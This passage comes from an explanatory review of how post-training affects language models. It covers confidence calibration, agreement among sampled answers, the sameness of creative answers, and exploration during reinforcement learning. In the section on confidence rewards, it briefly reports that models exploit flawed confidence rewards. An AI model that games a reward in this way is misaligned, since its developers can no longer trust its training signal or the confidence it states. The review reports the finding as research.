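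Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, used a narrower set of demonstrations, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single teacher model's mathematical solutions that had correct answers. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem. A majority vote over all of them was right 59.8% of the time, but a vote over only the 10% with the highest token confidence was right 54.4% of the time. For a copy trained with RL on the same problems, restricting the vote in this way raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

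So the SFT model's most confident solutions were a poor guide to the right answer. Its confidence was still useful during the reasoning. On one competition test, abandoning solutions when confidence dropped raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The experiment didn't include a model trained on several teachers, so it can't show that having only one caused the problem.

One finding counts against a simple link between narrowing and overconfidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions. The tuned models were more confident and gave less varied explanations for their answers. Both differences persisted after the researchers controlled for the chosen answer and the length of the explanation, and they concluded that tuning affects confidence and diversity separately. If so, a developer could reverse one effect without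 reversing the other.

The evidence closest to draft editing is a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it identified synthetic data and instruction tuning as main causes of poor calibration. But synthetic data are not the same as drafts that a person has corrected. These studies show that assistants are often overconfident after post-training. None of the five experiments described here varied only the breadth of the demonstrations, so the claim that narrow demonstrations contribute to this overconfidence is an inference from the cross-entropy argument.

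### When all the samples agree

Researchers use a score called AUROC to test whether disagreement among a model's sampled answers predicts errors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which measures this disagreement, had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on assistants. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that an assistant had got wrong with high confidence, it repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases.

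In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found the same problem on TruthfulQA. On 40% of 790 questions, all ten of an assistant's answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is 0 on every such question, so it can't rank them by risk. The entropy of the token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.60 on those questions, which is a weak signal. The 40% depends heavily on the grouping method. Liu compared pairs of adjacent words, and grouping by embeddings instead gave 79%.

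The share of single-group questions was 1% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the assistant version. Liu also tested a line of models built on Mistral after each training stage, and the share rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. In the Tülu 3 line, it was only 0.5% at the end of training. SFT was evidently not the main cause in the Mistral line, and the large differences between model families suggest that the details of training matter a lot. These results are a reason to doubt that draft editing alone would remove the warning, although Liu did not compare edited and unedited demonstrations.

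Reasoning in writing before answering can make a model's wrong answers match more often, even when its weights stay the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning first. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning. For the smaller model, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems. But the models also made fewer errors with reasoning. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the comparisons. Matching answers may therefore be right more often overall, while the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

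Althoubi also summarises a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues examined errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied. If editors tend to miss a model's most plausible misconceptions, the errors that draft editing reinforces would be repeated ones, which are the hardest to detect from disagreement between samples.

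### Training on the spread of answers

A developer could collect several independent answers to each question and train the model on their proportions, instead of choosing one answer. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes a task where five annotators judged how severe the cyberbullying in a comment was. A model trained only on the majority label was far from the annotators' split, with a Brier score of 0.294. Adjusting its probabilities with a small formula fitted to the annotators' proportions lowered the score to 0.144.

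A formula fitted only to the majority labels did nearly as well, at 0.164, so 87% of the improvement required no record of the annotators' disagreement. This weakens the case for training on the full spread of labels, at least when there are only a few fixed labels to choose from. The result also measures how well predictions match the annotators, which is the same as being right only if the annotators' disagreement tracks the truth.

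A model can also learn the spread of possible answers from single examples, but less efficiently. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning models to produce random numbers with specified probabilities. One gave the model the full set of probabilities for each next token, and the other gave it only individual numbers drawn from the distribution. The second method needed about ten times as many training updates, with fresh draws each time. Ordinary demonstrations resemble those individual draws if people write them independently, but ten edits of one draft are closer to a single draw copied ten times.

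### Repairing confidence afterwards

Some damage to calibration might not matter if developers can correct it later. For token probabilities, the simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested it on four assistants that had gone through DPO or RL. They also tried fine-tuning the assistants on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The average ECE across the four was:

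| Test | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same three sources | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Questions from a different source | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

The fine-tuned models were also slightly more accurate than before. These are large improvements for a modest amount of training, but the experiment covered only the probabilities of options in multiple-choice questions. The researchers leave longer answers to future work.

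Temperature scaling has a more basic limit when the overconfidence comes from edited drafts, because a single constant can lower confidence on every question but can't recover which questions had divided the annotators. In the ten-annotator example, dividing the scores by about 5.4 brings the probability of A from 0.9 back to 0.6, but it would also reduce a well-founded 0.99 for Canberra to 0.70.

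Capping how far DPO can push the preferred answer above the rejected one can also prevent some overconfidence during preference optimization. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with this cap for eight passes through the data, it made 35% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO. After one pass, it made only 2% fewer, so the cap mainly helps models that would otherwise be overtrained.

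Training can improve stated confidence directly. Under an ordinary reward for correct answers, a model loses nothing by guessing with complete assurance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes rewarding stated confidence as well. The version based on the Brier score gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If an answer is right with probability t and the model states confidence q, its expected reward is

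t² − (q − t)²

In the example, answering A earns 0.27 on average if the model states 90% confidence and 0.36 if it states 60%. Answering B and honestly stating 40% earns 0.16. The model therefore does best by giving the most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users who tolerate different amounts of risk. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models with a similar rule, a loss that is lowest when the model states the available percentage closest to its true chance of being right.

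These methods compare confidence with the truth rather than with what annotators wrote, so they could correct overconfidence that a model learned from edited drafts. But they need questions with checkable answers, and a poorly chosen reward can favor wrong answers. If the penalty in the example counted three times as much, answering A with honest confidence would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12, while giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

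Moving an answer to a different place in the conversation can make an assistant's stated confidence more accurate without training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that assistants were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own message than in the user's. Moving it to the user's message lowered confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26.

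Agreement among samples is harder to restore. An assistant trained to state its confidence accurately might answer A ten times out of ten and add "60% sure" each time. A program that compares only the answers would miss that warning. Sampling at a higher temperature helps little. When Liu raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped only from 40% to 38%.

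Rewording the question may work better. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked four assistants survey questions, such as what the most important problem is, 200 times each. Switching among ten paraphrases raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, while changes in spacing and punctuation had practically no effect. One model's answers to the "most important problem" question went from being as varied as a choice among about 3.5 equally likely options to a choice among about 18.5. Survey questions have no correct answers, though, so researchers still need to test whether the recovered variety appears mainly where a model is likely to be wrong.

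Even if an assistant's 60% confidence in A is well calibrated, the user learns only that A may be wrong and doesn't hear about B, which independent demonstrations would have preserved. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) addresses this by training models to reason over several possible answers instead of settling on one. A model trained this way could tell the user both that A is uncertain and that B is possible.

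## Creative work and questions on which people disagree

No fact settles which metaphor for time is best, or whether it is wrong to eat meat. If an assistant's answers to such requests become more alike, some of the answers lost may have been dull or badly argued, but they weren't errors in the way that naming Sydney as Australia's capital is. The argument that editing model drafts does harm should therefore be most convincing for these requests. Its strength depends partly on whether one considers a single user or all of the assistant's users.

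### One user and a million users

Someone who asks once for a metaphor sees one answer. Suppose the assistant gives answer y with probability q(y), and the user values that answer at u(y). Her expected benefit is

Σ q(y) u(y)

which is largest when the assistant always gives the answer with the highest value. An assistant with no response diversity at all would then serve her best. The same holds if users' tastes differ but the assistant can't tell the users apart, because u(y) then stands for the average value.

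Variety helps a single user when she asks for several answers and picks one. If she has a 60% chance of liking the river metaphor and an independent 50% chance of liking the thief metaphor, an assistant that offers the river twice has a 60% chance of pleasing her, while one that offers both metaphors has an 80% chance.

An idea can also lose value by becoming common among users. Teachers, editors and employers notice repetition because they read many texts on the same subject, though a river metaphor in a birthday card is no worse for appearing in a thousand other cards. Suppose a fresh river metaphor is worth 10 points to such a teacher, editor or employer and a fresh thief metaphor is worth 9, and each loses value in proportion to its share of what people write, up to half when everybody uses it. If an assistant always writes about rivers, the average value is 5. If it splits its answers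 evenly between the two, rivers are worth 7.5 and thieves 6.75, for an average of about 7.1.

An annotator who compares the two metaphors side by side doesn't see how often other people receive each one. She will prefer the river, and preference optimization will make it more common. Similarly, a laboratory that checks its demonstrations one at a time can approve every one and still end up with a repetitive set.

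### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that assistants give many people the same ideas. They collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, more than half of them for creative writing. For each of 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 answers per model from more than 70 models at temperature 1, and they discuss 25 of the models in detail. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

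A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

These similarities look very high compared with the similarities between answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues caution that this range only gives a sense of the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they would score well above 0.2 even if their ideas had nothing in common.

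For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took answers that Jiang's team had shared with them and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found some pairs by grouping the embeddings and others by having a language model label each answer's main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't show that two answers express the same idea.

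Part of the effect remains after this criticism. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61.2% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The comparison is rough because the 61.2% comes from pairs written by the same model with an unusual sampling method, while the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models. Even so, it suggests that models repeat ideas as well as formats.

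Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute a much-quoted example. Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors for time from 25 models and described two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. A language model later labelled 2,150 of the team's time metaphors by what they compared time to. Of these, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, while the rest included many rarer comparisons. Time was also an unusually favourable example, since it was among the least varied of twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models.

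This correction hardly helps someone who wants a fresh metaphor. Among 750 answers from fifteen newer models, 617 gave a single metaphor, and 85% of those were about rivers. Two people who each received a single-metaphor answer would both get a river about 72% of the time. The other answers were mostly lists of metaphors, which came largely from five of the models. A list gives each user more choice, even if every user gets the same list.

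Neither team measured how varied people's own answers are, which is the comparison that matters most for draft editing. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's study of one-word answers did include a human comparison, and models agreed with each other more than people did in 18 of 20 categories. Models' metaphors are therefore probably less varied than people's too, but a one-word answer, such as the name of a tree, takes much less invention than a metaphor.

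Jiang and colleagues had 25 annotators independently rate each of 750 model answers, and 25 compare each of 500 pairs. The annotators often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over the options. The scoring models that developers use in preference training matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed. Jiang and colleagues infer that training may favour one good answer over another that people like just as much.

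Part of that weaker match is expected, because correlations tend to fall when scores cover a smaller range, even if the scoring model's errors stay the same size. The annotators could also rate only what models had written, so their disagreement shows that people's tastes vary among the answers models produce, but not how much people would like answers that no model produces.

### Better stories that resemble each other

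Experiments with writers can test whether the individual benefit and the collective loss occur together. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had received help.

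Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4% and ratings of usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) by 3.7%. Access to up to five ideas raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% for the least creative writers but made little difference for the most creative.

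The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are small on a 100-point scale, but the scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points. Having several ideas to choose from did little to restore variety, perhaps because all of them came from the same model. The stories also moved closer to GPT-4's ideas, which is evidence that the ideas caused the increase in similarity.

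Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the model while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. The ratings of novelty don't contradict this, because each evaluator read only six stories, too few to notice that a plot was common.

The experiment suggests that draft editing would improve creative demonstrations most when the annotators are weak writers. Skilled writers would gain little and might still produce more uniform work. Draft editing could affect quality and similarity more than the experiment did, because the writers in the experiment received only a short idea and wrote every sentence themselves, whereas editors start from a complete draft.

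Other experiments mostly show the same loss of variety, but they show the gain in quality less consistently. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions than people working with AI, but the AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that AI raised people's creativity and reduced the diversity of their ideas. But according to the paper, the results for creativity varied too widely between studies to treat the gain as a general effect of AI.

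In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev compared finished essays and found a larger loss. Essays by people added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4. Nobody had edited GPT-4's essays, so this result is an upper limit on the loss from editing drafts, not an estimate of it.

The pattern also appears in chess. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players. Players who used AI to analyse their games improved but also converged on similar openings. Some of that convergence was probably players giving up weak openings, because in chess, unlike fiction, the result of a game shows whether the common choice is a good one.

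A collection of writing can lose one kind of content, and a similarity score won't identify which. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* randomly assigned people to three ways of writing stories with AI. The average story combined 3.55 genres when the AI did the least creative work and 4.07 when it did the most. But the collection also drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime. An assistant that learned from such stories might write inventive plots but seldom write about ordinary life.

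All these experiments concern people's work, and an assistant trained on that work might not copy the effect in full. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that they also cover few of the ways people could use a model. But they make it likely that edited drafts of stories would look better individually than as a set. This matters because Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stories lost about half their diversity in SFT alone.

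### Three ways to do justice to a disagreement

Contested questions raise concerns besides repetition. An assistant that gives every user the same answer about eating meat could influence what a whole society thinks, while one that gives each user a different answer could seem arbitrary. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things people might mean when they ask for a pluralistic model, which is broadly one that can represent a range of human values and views.

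Overton pluralism concerns the content of a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. For a question x, the window is the set

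W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

and an answer is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all of them. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, such an assistant would set out the case from animal suffering, the case from climate, the view that humans may use animals if they treat them well, and any other view that qualifies.

A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a perspective the user names. A user could ask how a utilitarian, a Buddhist or a cattle farmer would answer the question about meat, and the assistant would give an answer that such a person would recognise as their own. The answer need not mention any other view.

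A model has distributional pluralism if, across many samples, it gives each answer at the same rate as some chosen population would. If 20% of a country's adults think eating meat is wrong, a model that matches them would say so in 20% of its samples when asked for a verdict.

Draft editing could strengthen one of these abilities and weaken the other. The cross-entropy loss rewards a model for matching the proportions of different answers in its data, so demonstrations by independent writers tend to produce distributional pluralism. However, those proportions reflect the annotators, who may differ from the public in age, education and country. If the annotators instead edit drafts that set out several views, the assistant should learn to give balanced answers that vary less from one another.

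That exchange may be an improvement for someone who wants advice. An assistant with perfect distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does, so it could tell her on Monday that eating meat is wrong and on Tuesday that it is fine, with no new argument. This is useful for researchers simulating a survey, but a person making up her own mind would probably prefer the arguments in one place.

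Each form also has its own problems, which Sorensen and colleagues discuss. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly drawn window gives fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Steering can reduce a group to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism repeats popular views even when they are harmful. It also requires a developer to choose whose views to match, and an assistant used in every country has no obvious reference population.

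### Longer answers that give both sides

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether the exchange takes place. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta made from it. They sampled five answers, at temperature 0.5, to each of 434 short questions on controversial subjects and 50 broader requests for information or advice.

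The researchers measured the similarity of two answers as the share of distinct word stems the answers had in common, leaving out very common words. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested the base model with a prompt that contained instructions and three example answers written by people, which made it behave like an assistant without further training.

| Model | Similarity, controversial questions | Helpfulness, controversial questions | Similarity, broader requests | Helpfulness, broader requests |
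|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 2.21 | 0.11 | 3.08 |
| Base model with three examples | 0.23 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 4.34 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 0.34 | 4.94 |

The assistant's answers to controversial questions were about twice as similar to one another as the base model's (0.36 versus 0.17), but they were also about eleven times as long. Long answers on the same subject probably share more words, so length may explain part of the rise. For the broader requests, more than half of the rise appeared when the base model was simply shown three examples, so answering like an assistant raises similarity somewhat even when nobody changes the model.

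GPT-4 then sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. Llama 2 Chat presented both sides much more often, and its five answers to a question usually fell into the same class. It therefore showed less distributional pluralism than the base model but more Overton pluralism.

The researchers also checked whether the assistant had lost anything useful. They had GPT-4 judge how much of the content in each of the base model's answers to the broader requests also appeared in an answer from Llama 2 Chat. When the assistant's answer left out much of the base model's content, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. One was a block of computer data. The assistant also made most of the points in the base model's helpful answers.

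Lake and colleagues' explanation is a serious reply to the worry about pluralism. They attribute the apparent loss of diversity mostly to removing unhelpful material and combining several answers into one longer answer. A user who once had to ask five times to get five points can now get them all at once. If the same holds for assistants trained on edited drafts, low response diversity on the question about meat would be a poor measure of how many views the user sees.

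Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost nearly four fifths of its diversity on prompts about contested values, but they measured diversity as the distance between answers. That distance can fall to zero even when every answer sets out the same six views, so judging the harm also requires counting the views within each answer.

### Which views the answer leaves out

Lake and colleagues used the base model's answers as the standard for what the assistant should include, so a view that the base model doesn't express can't count as missing. They name this as a limitation, especially for perspectives from cultures that its training text underrepresents. The method could also miss rare views. A view that the base model expresses in 5% of its answers has only a 23% chance of appearing among five samples, and sampling at temperature 0.5 makes rare answers even rarer.

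The test for useful content has a related weakness. GPT-4 judged both whether a point was missing and whether the base model's answer was helpful. It could give an unfamiliar view a low rating if the base model expressed it in clumsy prose. The loss of that view would then look like quality filtering, even if some readers would have valued it. The researchers generally agreed with GPT-4's ranking of answers in a small sample, but that doesn't test this possibility directly.

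The category "both" is also coarse. An answer that weighs animal suffering against nutrition presents both sides, but it may omit religious duty, the climate and the livelihoods of herding peoples. For other questions, giving both sides is a fault. One of the controversial questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and an assistant that treats the two answers as equally reasonable creates a false balance.

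Suppose reasonable people hold six views on eating meat. Writers working alone each mention two, and different writers mention different ones. The model's drafts mention the same four every time, and the editors add no others. An assistant trained on the edited drafts gives each user four views, while one trained on the independent writers' work gives each user two. Across all its users, however, the second assistant presents all six views, while the first never presents two of them, even if each of its answers seems balanced.

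Developers can measure how many views an answer includes and train models to include more. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, started from a dataset that lists perspectives on everyday moral situations. They trained small models with RL, rewarding them for covering more of the listed perspectives and for not repeating any. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had an average coverage score of 16.6 without an explicit request for several perspectives and 27.2 with one. After training, it scored 46.7 without the request.

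The low score before training suggests that a small assistant presents only some of the relevant views by default, which makes Lake and colleagues' result less reassuring. But a language model wrote the dataset's perspectives, which people then reviewed, so the score measures how closely answers match a model-written list. Training also taught the models the dataset's format, which may have made their answers easier to match. After training, coverage was lower for situations with ten perspectives (42.3) than for those with five (54.6).

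Lake and colleagues tested a small model from 2023 and compared only the beginning and end of its training, so they can't say which stage produced the two-sided answers or whether a larger, newer assistant behaves the same way. The Olmo 3 results place most of the loss of diversity on contested values in SFT, but they measure how much the answers vary, not which views remain. A model could become less varied in one stage and acquire the opinion it settles on in another. This difference matters for draft editing because a developer who finds that SFT determines a model's opinions has much more reason to worry about who wrote the drafts.

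### Asking for variety

One objection to the argument for harm is that users can ask for variety when they want it. If an assistant can still produce a hundred different metaphors on request, training has changed only its default answer.

Raising the temperature added little variety to the Olmo 3 base model's answers, and it can also make the text worse. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites earlier work in which a higher temperature increased incoherence more than novelty. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, including those that are ungrammatical or make no sense, and does not specifically favor different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method that discards tokens much less probable than the most probable one, which allowed them to raise the temperature to 2. Most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

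The team saw this as a reason to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method shows little about others. They also cite a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected, in which min-p produced no more diversity than ordinary sampling.

Instructions work better, particularly if they specify the kind of variety the user wants. Jain and colleagues had a model sort each request into one of their eight types of task, then added that type's definition of a real difference to the prompt. For creative writing, they asked for differences in elements such as tone and genre. The model either wrote several answers at once or wrote a new one with its earlier answers in view.

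For metaphors involving time, the more specific instructions moved GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash away from their usual river metaphors. On a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers covered 1.7 times as much area for GPT-4o, 3.5 times as much for Claude and 1.6 times as much for Gemini. Jain and colleagues report that the method increased functional diversity on tasks where users want it and kept the answers uniform where they don't. They also argue that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may disappear when both are measured in a way that suits the task.

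The areas on the plot are weak evidence because a few outlying answers can enlarge them greatly and two dimensions leave out most of the differences between embeddings. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data on metaphors, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Jain and colleagues' main measure of functional diversity is more informative, but the judge models used the same definitions that were in the writing models' prompts. Answers that differed in tone or genre, as instructed, would count as different even if a reader found the difference superficial.

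Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler changes to the prompt, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés or telling the model it is a poet known for startling images. They tested five wordings with fifteen models and twelve subjects. All five raised the embedding-based measures of diversity in most comparisons. Under the most effective wordings, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers whose main idea the labelling model could identify.

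However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers whose main idea the labelling model couldn't identify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might be the most original or just obscure, and the researchers did not establish whether quality fell. Prompting seems able to move a model away from its usual metaphor, but the evidence that it adds many more ideas is weaker.

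The format a prompt requests can also reduce variety unintentionally. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models to pick a word. When they had to return it in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Square brackets around the answer did not have this effect. Many applications request JSON in prompts that their users can't see or change, so those users may receive less varied suggestions than people who type the same question into a chat window.

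These results make the harm from narrow demonstrations to creative work smaller but don't remove it. A novelist who dislikes the river can ask for something else, but a person who wants one line for a speech will probably use the first one the assistant gives. Developers can help by adding such requests themselves, so that users don't have to think of them. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes a related remedy, in which people develop ideas with a range of AI characters instead of one.

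A strong default can also persist after a user asks for something else. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening said otherwise, the nurse was typically a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening mentioned a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes contrived the plot so that the nurse was still a woman. This is one older model and one prompt, but it shows that a model may not follow even a simple instruction to depart from its default.

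Prompting has a further limit on contested questions, because people can ask only for perspectives they know about. A user who has heard the Buddhist case against eating meat can request it, and a model with steerable pluralism will supply it. If she doesn't know that some herding peoples have few other sources of food, she won't think to ask for their view. She could ask for every reasonable view, but Fu and colleagues' small models covered only a minority of the listed perspectives even when the prompt asked for several.

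## Exploration in later reinforcement learning

Developers who continue training an assistant with RL also need its answers to vary, because in RL the model learns from answers it has sampled itself. If SFT on edited drafts has made a good strategy rare, the model will seldom sample it, and training will have few chances to reward it.

### What a model can learn from its own samples

Most experiments on this question use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores each answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score, then makes answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong or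 all 16 are right, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

An answer that the model never samples never gets a score, so RL can't strengthen it directly. Suppose only one strategy solves a problem, and the model uses it with probability p. The chance that at least one of 16 samples uses it is 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is 56% when p is 5% and 8% when p is 0.5%. At 0.5%, the model would need about 164 samples per prompt to reach a 56% chance.

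RL can still teach a model to use a rare strategy. Across 1,000 such prompts, the model would find it on about 77 instead of 560, and each reward would make it slightly more likely to appear again. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, success on an easy problem can also make the strategy more likely on a harder one. Narrowing therefore mostly slows this kind of learning, though it can prevent it if the run ends too soon or the strategy has practically disappeared. Researchers still dispute whether RL can also take a model to solutions that the original could never have produced, as Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*.

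For RL to favor a strategy, it must also get more reward than the alternatives. Listing the divisors of 196 and factoring the number both give 9, so a program that checks only the final number rewards both equally. Factoring gets more reward only on problems where listing fails, such as large numbers with dozens of divisors. Suppose the model factors in 5% of its samples after training on independent writers' demonstrations, but in only 0.5% after training on edited drafts, most of which list the divisors. Both assistants would count the divisors of 196 correctly. On the large numbers, RL would find a factoring solution for 56% of problems with the first assistant and 8% with the second.

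RL also tends not to restore variety among strategies that work equally well. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove this for a simplified model that chooses among several equally good actions and one bad one. With small enough training steps, GRPO eventually puts all the probability on a single good action, because an action rewarded by chance becomes more likely to be chosen and rewarded again. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty and a simpler RL algorithm, the good actions keep their original proportions, so a model that used listing nine times as often as factoring would continue to do so.

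The proof applies to training that continues indefinitely, with no generalization between problems. Real runs are much shorter, which may be one reason why RL applied directly to the Olmo 3 base model preserved most of its diversity. The result still strengthens the argument for harm in one respect, because a lost strategy is unlikely to return by itself, which makes varied demonstrations more valuable at the start of RL. But it also weakens the argument, because RL may eventually discard much of that variety anyway, so an assistant that started with more varied strategies might not end up more varied.

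### When SFT makes a good strategy common

SFT can also help exploration. If demonstrations raise a correct strategy from 0.5% of samples to 20%, the chance that at least one of 16 samples uses it rises from 8% to 97%. The model's answers may become much less diverse because the strategy replaces many kinds of failure, but the change is still good for RL overall.

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.1 out of 100 on a set of mathematics tests. RL alone raised the score to 3.0. SFT on about 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, followed by RL, raised it to 70.4. The model needed examples before it could produce enough correct answers to learn from during RL.

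Most of that gain came from SFT, since the model already scored 67.7 before RL began. SFT's advantage over RL was smaller for a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers estimated that RL alone would level off at 74.3, while SFT alone reached 76.9 and SFT followed by RL reached 78.1. Methods that mix imitation and RL in one stage were less stable and scored lower on this model. The researchers concluded that SFT followed by RL works best.

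Ding and colleagues also found that a long SFT stage led to a slightly higher estimated final score than a short one. They ran RL from several points in SFT, fitted a curve to each run's progress, and estimated where it would level off. With the 889,000 solutions, the highest estimate was 84.0, reached after the model's loss on unseen examples had stopped falling. But the estimate was already 82.5 at the earliest point they tested, after a twentieth of the computation. The model scored 69.2 at that point, so RL had much more left to add.

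Training for too long was harmful on a smaller set of 102,000 easy problems. The estimated ceiling reached 78.8, then fell to 74.4 after the model had clearly overfitted (its loss on unseen examples had risen well above its lowest value). By then RL could add only about one point. These ceilings come from fitted curves, so differences of a point or two may not mean much, but this fall is larger.

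SFT probably helps most when the model rarely succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models trained to search the web and write reports, notes that about half of the systems it covers skip SFT for simplicity, while developers who include it report more stable early training. One system that performs long web searches needed a modest amount of SFT because early rewards were so sparse. In such a case, repetitive demonstrations would be better than none.

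### When more SFT leaves less to discover

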